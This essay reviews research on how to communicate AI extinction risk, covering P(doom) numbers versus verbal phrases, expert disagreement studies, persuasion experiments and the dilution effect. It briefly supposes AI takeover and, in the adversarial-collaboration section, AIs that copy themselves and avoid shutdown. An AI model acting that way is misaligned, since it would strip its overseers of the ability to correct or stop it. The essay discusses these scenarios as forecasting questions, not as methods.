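The explanation was that people hear a recommendation in the wording. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy. "A 25% chance of rising" could be a reason to buy or not to buy, and participants in the second experiment found it less clear as a recommendation. People give an adviser more credit for clear advice when it works and more blame when it fails. "Likely" and "75%" both sound like advice to buy, so it made no difference which one the adviser used. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the advice had seemed and whether it had worked, the mathematical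 accuracy of the forecast had almost no further connection with credibility.

This makes the usual advice, to use numbers because they protect a forecaster's reputation, much weaker for warnings of extinction. Numbers protect it when the unlikely event happens, but after an extinction nobody would be left to judge the forecaster. If the event doesn't happen, the experiments suggest that a low number earns less credit than "unlikely". But someone trying to raise the alarm would say "there is a real chance of extinction", not "extinction is unlikely", and "a real chance" points towards the event, as a number does. Jenkins and colleagues expected phrases like "a chance" to do about as well as a number. If so, the choice between "10%" and "a real chance" may matter little for a speaker's reputation, and there are better reasons for choosing one over the other.

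### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Intelligence agencies have long worried that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific and leads officials to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security professionals, most of them senior military officers, and on 3,017 members of the public.

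In the first of their two experiments, participants read about a possible hostage rescue, drone strike or mission to support local forces. Some saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and others as a matching number, such as 65%. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be keener to act and less keen to wait.

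Among members of the public, average support for acting was instead 0.45 points lower with numbers. In one group of 199 security professionals, who considered only the hostage rescue, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In another group of 208, who considered all three operations, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious is therefore mixed, but neither group showed signs that numbers make them reckless.

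Participants never rated how scientific the estimates seemed, so some may have overrated the numbers and still been cautious. A simple explanation for their caution is that "65%" reminds people of the 35% chance of failure more than "likely" does. If so, numbers might also weaken support for expensive precautions, because "a 10% chance of extinction" reminds people of the 90% chance that extinction won't happen.

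The second experiment, which tested the people who produce the estimates, gives more reason for concern. Participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or a set of seven phrases. Those who used percentages expressed more certainty than their accuracy justified, and the effect was strongest among those who were worst at the task. A phrase like "very likely" covers a wide range of probabilities, so it leaves room for error that "95%" does not. Listeners may therefore handle numbers better than many experts fear, but some people who give estimates may express too much certainty when they use them.

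### What numbers revealed about a disagreement

The best-known estimate of existential risk is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest part of this was a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Ord presented his figures for individual risks as rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave figures anyway because readers interpret words such as "grave" in very different ways. He put the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million, and it would be hard to convey in words how much smaller that is than the risk from AI.

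Other careful people put the risk from AI much lower. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which had 22 participants. Eleven were worried about AI and had expertise in the subject. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

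The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the concerned group spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The researchers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

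The numbers also showed where the two groups agreed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years, including through extinction, large falls in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

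The groups therefore agreed far more about whether AI was dangerous than about how soon the danger would arrive. Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and both groups could have signed a statement that AI poses a serious long-term risk. That statement would not have shown that one group thought a catastrophe this century was more than 150 times as likely as the other did.

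The researchers had hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AIs that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But even one of the top questions was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

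Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what this meant. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to, since the historical evidence favors the other side. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that failing to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. Both points seem fair. The superforecasters' records give us some reason to trust them, but they earned those records on questions about the near future, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

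### Two figures from autumn 2026

Those forecasts came from a long research project, but most people see P(doom) in a headline, and the figure often changes on the way there. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then put his own figure at more than 10% within a decade. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than", which turned a lower limit into an estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" but combined his two sentences into a chance that AI *could* kill everyone. Strictly, that is a different claim, since one can be certain that a loaded gun could kill someone and still think it very unlikely that it will.

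Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger giving a number at all. Gold, a software engineer, thinks most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also recommends a response by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

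In November the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a higher figure with a much shorter deadline, a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the full sentence, which includes being dead or enslaved but also collateral damage such as a major war. Although the figure is twice Hubinger's, it covers many outcomes that most people would survive.

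Wennerberg objected to how the two men delivered their figures, without trying to judge whether either figure was right. He complained that Hubinger mentioned human extinction in the tone of a fun fact and that Shlegeris buried it in "paragraphs of dry qualifiers". He thought most people who believed such things would be out of their minds with fear, so a calm and careful post made it hard to believe the writer meant it. He found the protesters who carry signs saying AI will kill us all more convincing, at least in their sincerity.

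Five days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributed the same 20% sentence to Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wilkins asked why people who believed this wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". That is a reasonable question about sincerity, because a speaker's behaviour is some evidence of what they believe. But their behaviour is weak evidence about AI, since a person can hold a well-founded belief and respond to it badly, or think that working inside a company is the best way to reduce the danger.

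These reactions suggest that people may take a bare number too seriously, as Gold feared, or be unable to take it seriously at all, as Wennerberg observed.

### The case against P(doom)

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most thorough version of Gold's objection in 2024. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, on a tested theory, or on personal judgement. There are no past cases similar to AI causing extinction, and no theory of AI development like those physicists use to predict the paths of asteroids, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's record can't be used to assess their judgement of very rare events, because someone could greatly overestimate such risks for years before it showed in their scores. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these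 probabilities, and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

This is a good reason not to treat a P(doom) as a measurement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's failure to bring its two groups together supports that conclusion. But the same objection applies to stating the risk in words. When Ngo wrote of a "significant chance" that AIs would end up in control, he had no more past cases to draw on than Hubinger did. If Hubinger had said "a real chance" instead of ">10%", he would have been making the same guess from the same evidence, and his audience would have known less about what he thought. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also requires a rough idea of the odds, because a measure that makes sense for any risk between 1% and 50% may waste money if the risk is one in a billion.

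The better response to false authority is to say where the number came from. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that expert knowledge has little practical value unless people know how sound it is. Hubinger did say that the figure was what he "personally" thought. He could have answered much of Gold's complaint by adding that the figure was not based on data and that well-informed colleagues had very different ones.

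Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, objects to P(doom) for a different reason. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) calls it a "badly misleading" concept because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Some choices would make catastrophe almost inevitable, and others would make it extremely unlikely. Nielsen had grown frustrated with people at AI companies who talked about their P(doom) as if it were a weather forecast, when their own decisions could change the probability.

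A single figure can leave out a lot of information about risk. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if companies build superintelligence as fast as they can and 5% if they proceed carefully, and that there is a 30% chance they will rush. The overall probability is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%. Someone who hears only "18.5%" misses the most useful fact in the example, that proceeding carefully instead of rushing cuts the risk by nine-tenths.

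Speakers can fix this by giving a probability for each choice. Christiano did something like this in a 2026 lecture, where he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. *The Problem*, by MIRI researchers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), also includes a condition, saying that the expected outcome is human extinction if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques. But people can easily drop such conditions when they repeat a forecast. Wilkins opened his article on the lecture by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. He was presenting Christiano's estimate for the most reckless path as possibly the best available odds, and adding a deadline that wasn't in the remark he quoted.

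Conditions may also explain some apparent contradictions. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%, but also that he thought the "existential threat" was more than 50%. The second remark has no deadline and may cover more than extinction, so he could sincerely hold both views. A newspaper that prints either figure as "Hinton's P(doom)" omits the details readers need to judge whether the two conflict.

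Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people should usually avoid turning a gut feeling into a probability, because numbers should be derived from other numbers. Someone with no data and no procedure for calculating the answer may do better to rely on their ordinary sense of what is likely than to invent a figure and calculate with it. Yudkowsky does not doubt the danger itself. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, describes AI labs as building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction" and gives no percentage.

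Friedman and colleagues' second experiment gives Yudkowsky some support, since people became more overconfident when they had to use percentages. But if a speaker avoids numbers to avoid false precision, listeners may each supply their own. In the second experiment with the financial adviser, people who read "likely" took it to mean 63% on average, and people who read "unlikely" took it to mean 48%, with very wide disagreement around both. Jenkins and colleagues cite studies in which people used "unlikely" for outcomes more extreme than any that had ever occurred, as if it meant close to 0%.

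Vague words also let speakers change what they claim to have meant, which Friedman and colleagues call "elastic redefinition". Someone who warned of "a serious risk" can claim to have been right if disaster strikes, and otherwise say they only called it a risk. A speaker who gives a number at least has to defend that number.

How much a number can be tested depends on what it covers and how often the speaker repeats it. Suppose you think Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's figure of almost zero are equally likely to be right. Hubinger gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the sceptic gives it almost 100%, so if humanity survives, your confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. His figure is more useful for comparing his view with other people's now than for finding out later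 who was right.

Shlegeris's figure is easier to test because it has a one-year deadline and includes disasters that many people would survive. If you started out 50% confident in him, a year without such a disaster would lower your confidence to about 44%. If he gave the same 20% every year for five years and no disaster happened, it would fall to about 25%. Someone who had warned of "a very real possibility" over the same period could still say that nothing had proved them wrong.

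## Whether general warnings or concrete stories persuade more

People can learn from a figure such as 10% how worried a speaker is, but they can't picture a disaster from it. A story can help them picture one, which may make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. A story may also keep people reading, and it can describe a single victim, which helps because many people feel more for one person in trouble than for thousands.

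But a story about AI can fail where a plainer warning wouldn't. It may remind people of *The Terminator* and be treated as fiction. It also contains more claims that readers might not believe. Extra detail can make a story feel more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy, but presumably only when readers find the detail believable. A story that is easy to tell may also be wrong. One expert interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* admired the stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books about advanced AI, but said this didn't mean that those stories described the greatest risk.

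### Stories about one person

Tabi Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether describing a single victim makes people more worried. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short account of an AI harm, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. One version of each account followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the problem's scale. Both versions raised concern, but the one with a victim raised it by 0.06 more on the researchers' measure, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

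Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, though the caption on one chart appears to have this backwards. Once the researchers accounted for vividness, including a victim made no significant difference. That fits the idea that victims worry people by making a danger easier to picture. But the researchers didn't assign vividness at random, so something else about the more vivid stories could be responsible.

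Both versions were specific, since a statistic about the size of a problem also rules out other possible sizes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about vividness than about specificity. It also didn't include extinction among the harms. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so a story can be compelling even if the harm hasn't happened yet.

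Ward and colleagues also suggested that describing billions of AIs earning money and renting computers might be more effective than describing an AI that has to copy a strawberry cell by cell. They tested neither description, and neither has a victim. When *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* appeared on LessWrong, one reader replied that studies like this are easy to overgeneralize, and that making such stories too specific seems to backfire.

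A study on other subjects gives some support to the reader's second point. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, these stories described waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 people, they described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. For comparison, some participants read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

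Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. But it changed policy opinions much more on satellites (0.54) than on science funding (0.16). Compared with unrelated writing, it changed opinions on science funding by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, personal stories about AI may change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar.

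The participants' comments show that the same detail can both help and hurt a story. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what people thought worked and in what they thought didn't. Some found that it made the problem real, while others said nobody would wait that long with a serious illness. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this the "specificity-credibility tradeoff". In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet opinions changed most in that experiment, which suggests that a detail can make a story less believable to some readers without making it less persuasive on average.

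Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. In the first experiment, about 13% of the comments on what hadn't worked were about this. A story about one family's last days after an AI takeover could have the same problem, because readers might remember the family but not what the AI company did wrong.

### Warnings about catastrophe

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested warnings much closer in subject to extinction. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes what people believe about it. Among 718 readers, it made little or no difference. They gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including a claim that AI might soon rival the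 power of nuclear weapons.

After reading the packet, people took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed people's views as if it hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. People also became less confident that safety testing works, with a Bayes factor of about 37. However, the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions or their order may have caused some of that drop.

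The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to the main claim. The packet may therefore have made people dislike AI more without convincing them of the specific danger. Hou and colleagues included the packet only to check whether one reading session could change opinions at all, and they had no matching packet with a detailed story.

The figures from a Harvard event in March 2026 look more dramatic. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the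 chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The median estimate moved from the "40–60%" range to the "60–80%" range, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because the survey offered ranges instead of asking for exact numbers. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

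These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares also asked them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates. There was no control group. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just listened to Soares for an hour and he was also running the survey. The audience heard a talk, a debate and answers to questions, so nobody can tell which of these changed their minds.

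An informal poll shows why a control group matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. One argument was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It did poorly at raising estimates, but two of the other arguments did worse.

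In the main round of 500 people, the real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Across the round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. In an earlier round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised it. Those numbers are very small, and AI Impacts did not assign people to the two rounds at random. But if the pattern is real, an objection can affect readers' beliefs more than the argument it answers.

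The least persuasive argument was that experts are worried, though people who warn about AI use it often. A commenter plausibly suggested that participants may have found the experts' estimates reassuring. The argument mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but participants' own estimates averaged 24% before they read anything. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as dangerous tools and the speed of change, rather than about AI as a rival species.

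### Jobs, children and nearer dates

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They say that a very general warning, such as a slogan that everyone will die, makes people defensive, and that a very detailed one, such as *AI 2027*, feels unrealistic because readers have no intuition for such rapid growth.

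In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

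This is useful evidence about which subjects people prefer, but a message can rank last and still persuade people. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed a petition. They also varied the subject of the messages rather than the amount of detail about one subject. Their results don't show that concrete stories work better, either. One of the mental health messages was a short story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

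Trippenbach and colleagues also had an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand rules on AI. The team wrote the messages and used the results to support a campaign strategy. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the messages about extinction to fail.

Their strategy has the same problem as Alice's attempt to recruit Bob. They hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce the largest risks. But someone who worries about their job may instead want retraining or unemployment benefits, and have no opinion on whether companies should build superintelligence. The researchers' own focus groups give another reason to doubt the strategy, because people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job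 with political action.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people take AI's threat to jobs more seriously. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes their experiment on 2,440 American adults. Participants read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. Nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned, or more supportive of retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. The three dated versions combined did raise concern about unemployment, but not support for any of the policies.

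UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. The difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups may have been chance, so the result doesn't show that 2060 worked better. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. Still, their survey is the cleanest test of any single part of specificity, and it gives no reason to expect that naming an early year will frighten people into supporting a policy.

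### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a general claim that AI could cause extinction with a detailed scenario of the same extinction while keeping everything else the same. Two small studies come close.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and gave each of them one of four texts at random: an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction.

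The experts' opinions barely moved, and no text did significantly better than another. Russell's argument got the most favourable ratings. One expert dismissed their text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that theirs extended a trend on a graph without justification. Field thinks the similar reactions suggest that experts hold firm worldviews that a short text can't shift. That may be so, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so even a fairly large difference between the texts could have gone unnoticed.

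Noah Wilson ran a similar pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives. Each person read one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an abstract argument about how AIs pursue goals, an analogy for superintelligence or a story about people gradually losing control. The story had the highest average increase in concern on Wilson's scale, at 1.88, and the abstract argument had the lowest, at 1.24. But the differences among the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the true differences are as large as those observed, detecting them reliably would take about 200 readers.

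Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, also asked people how much the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their opinions before and after they read it. Almost four in five said they had become more concerned. Some may have said so because the text was obviously meant to make them more concerned.

The table shows why none of these comparisons can settle the question.

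| Study | Main difference between the groups | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | One victim or statistics | Vividness |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Writing a personal story or reading an expert's | Plot, effort and personal relevance |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Subject of the message | Who suffers, and how soon |
| Menon and Zhang, UC Merced | Year of the job losses | How believable the forecast seemed |
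| Field | Argument, scenario, essay or news article | Author, subject and style |
| Wilson | Expert opinion, argument, analogy or story | Type of evidence and path to disaster |

A better experiment would give every reader the same outcome, probability and source, and vary only how much the text says about how the outcome happens. The general version would need neutral material to make it equally long. Half the readers would also see a correct criticism of an incidental detail, such as an explanation of why the bioweapon in the story wouldn't work. If those readers became much less worried about extinction, the extra detail would have let critics weaken belief in a claim that their criticism had little bearing on.

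### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another common complaint is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions or disinformation. This distraction would come from the main claim rather than from criticism of an incidental detail, so it could happen with or without a detailed story.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords similarly thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds that when wealthy countries focus on extinction,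 they may encourage more investment in AI while ignoring people in poorer countries who are already suffering its effects.

The complaint depends on two causal claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from present harms. Either claim could be false. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the rapid progress that followed may have made people worry about extinction. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms. The article accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but they might have been just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction.

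Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various effects, how likely those effects were and how much they would matter.

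Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make present harms seem less important. In the first experiment, people who saw these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

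In the second experiment, however, headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran the third experiment, their largest, partly to check the earlier results. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Because the apparent drop didn't reappear in the larger sample, it is weak evidence that people who read about extinction stop caring about present harms, and the experiments as a whole count fairly strongly against that idea.

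The experiments are weaker evidence against what the House of Lords committee feared. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Researchers could test whether it did by comparing the money and parliamentary time that went to present harms before and after the extinction warnings of 2023. They would also have to separate the effect of those warnings from that of ChatGPT, which came out six months before the Center for AI Safety published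 its statement.

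## Why critics settle on details, with three earlier warnings

Critics have time to check only a few parts of a warning, and they often choose the ones that are easiest to check. In September 1990, anyone could look up the price of copper in a newspaper, but checking whether humanity was using up the planet would have required decades of data on soil, water, energy and fisheries, and some agreement on how to weigh them.

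The evidence for this comes from cases rather than experiments. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) listed measures that would show whether metals were running out, such as the grade of ore that companies mine and the capital needed to produce a ton of pure metal. She noted that these numbers were not readily available but metal prices were, so people argued about prices. An easy check is still worth making if the detail is essential, but how easy a detail is to check has no bearing on whether it is essential.

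### Harder questions for unwelcome claims

Critics also look harder at claims they don't like. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment on 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't, and rated how well each had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave 1.5 to the study that supported their view and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave −0.3 to the study that supported theirs and −2.1 to the other.

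The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and critics' objections. When supporters of the death penalty had seen only the result that went against them, they said it had moved them 0.7 points away from the death penalty. After reading the methods and objections, they reported a shift of 0.7 points towards it. Opponents, reading about the study they disliked, first reported a shift of 0.4 points in favour, then one of 0.9 points against. The details seem to have helped people reject an unwelcome result. But the students read the critics' objections along with the methods, so the objections may account for most of the change.

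Researchers repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found equally one-sided ratings. The change between the two stages was less clear. Opponents again turned further against the unwelcome study after reading the details, but supporters had resisted theirs from the start, and the details made little difference to them.

The 1979 experiment can't show that evidence drives opposing sides further apart, though people often cite it as proof, because every student read both studies and then estimated how much their own opinion had changed. When the later researchers randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, similarly found that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. So a reader may criticize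 a warning's details and still come away a little more worried.

There is better evidence that people spend more effort on claims they dislike. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people took longer over arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Peter Ditto and David Lopez had found something similar in 1992. They told students that a strip of paper would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency, but it was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result than those who thought it meant good news, and were more likely to test themselves again.

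Some of this extra effort is reasonable. If a claim contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence, a mistake in the claim is a likely explanation, so it makes sense to look for one. A warning of human extinction contradicts most people's experience of how new technologies turn out. The scrutiny becomes a problem when someone finds a fault in an incidental detail and stops there, as though they had found the mistake they were looking for. None of these experiments tested whether people do that, since nobody had to choose between attacking a central premise and a side issue.

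### When weak points dilute strong ones

A weak detail might weaken a warning even if no critic mentions it. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported that people make less extreme predictions about someone when they receive irrelevant facts along with useful ones. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. For example, you may predict poor grades for a student who rarely studies, but predict grades closer to the average if you also learn that he considers himself cheerful, even though that is irrelevant.

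This result may not be real. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades, with or without irrelevant information. They published their plan in advance, used a much larger sample than the early studies, and found no sign of dilution.

A different version has held up better. In six experiments with 3,059 Americans, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017, *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*) found that people judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when the advertisement listed minor ones alongside the serious ones. This is a mistake, because adding dry mouth to a list that already includes stroke doesn't make a drug safer. People seem to average the items when they should add them up.

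A warning that lists several routes to catastrophe is more like the drug advertisement than the grade prediction. If readers average the strength of the routes, they will worry less about four strong routes and two weak ones than about the four strong ones alone, so a writer who adds weak routes for completeness will weaken the case. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was judging a risk of extinction.

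Dilution seems to conflict with the conjunction fallacy, in which an extra detail makes a claim seem *more* likely. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart suggest how both could happen. They argue from two experiments that an irrelevant detail changes how typical a person seems of a category. A detail that fits the category badly weakens the prediction, and one that fits well can strengthen it. "Active in the feminist movement" fit Linda well, but a strange event in an AI scenario may not fit anyone's idea of the future, and so may make the scenario seem less likely.

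*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers another partial explanation for dilution, one that matters more for critics: people normally assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If so, readers of a detailed scenario will tend to assume that the argument depends on every detail, and will think it weaker when a critic refutes one. A writer can reduce this risk by saying which details are only examples.

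### What everyone can discuss

In the 1950s the historian C. Northcote Parkinson described a finance committee that approves a nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes and then argues for 45 minutes about a bicycle shed. Few members understand reactors, and those who do would find it too much trouble to explain them, but everyone can picture a shed. Parkinson called this the law of triviality, and programmers still complain of "bikeshedding" when colleagues argue over something small.

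Parkinson invented the committee for a satire, so his law is an anecdote, though one that many people recognize. The nearest experimental evidence is about a slightly different problem. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) had groups of students choose between candidates for student president. When each member knew different things about the best candidate, the groups often failed to combine this information and picked someone else, because they mostly discussed what they all already knew. The experiment shows that groups favour familiar material, which is not necessarily trivial.

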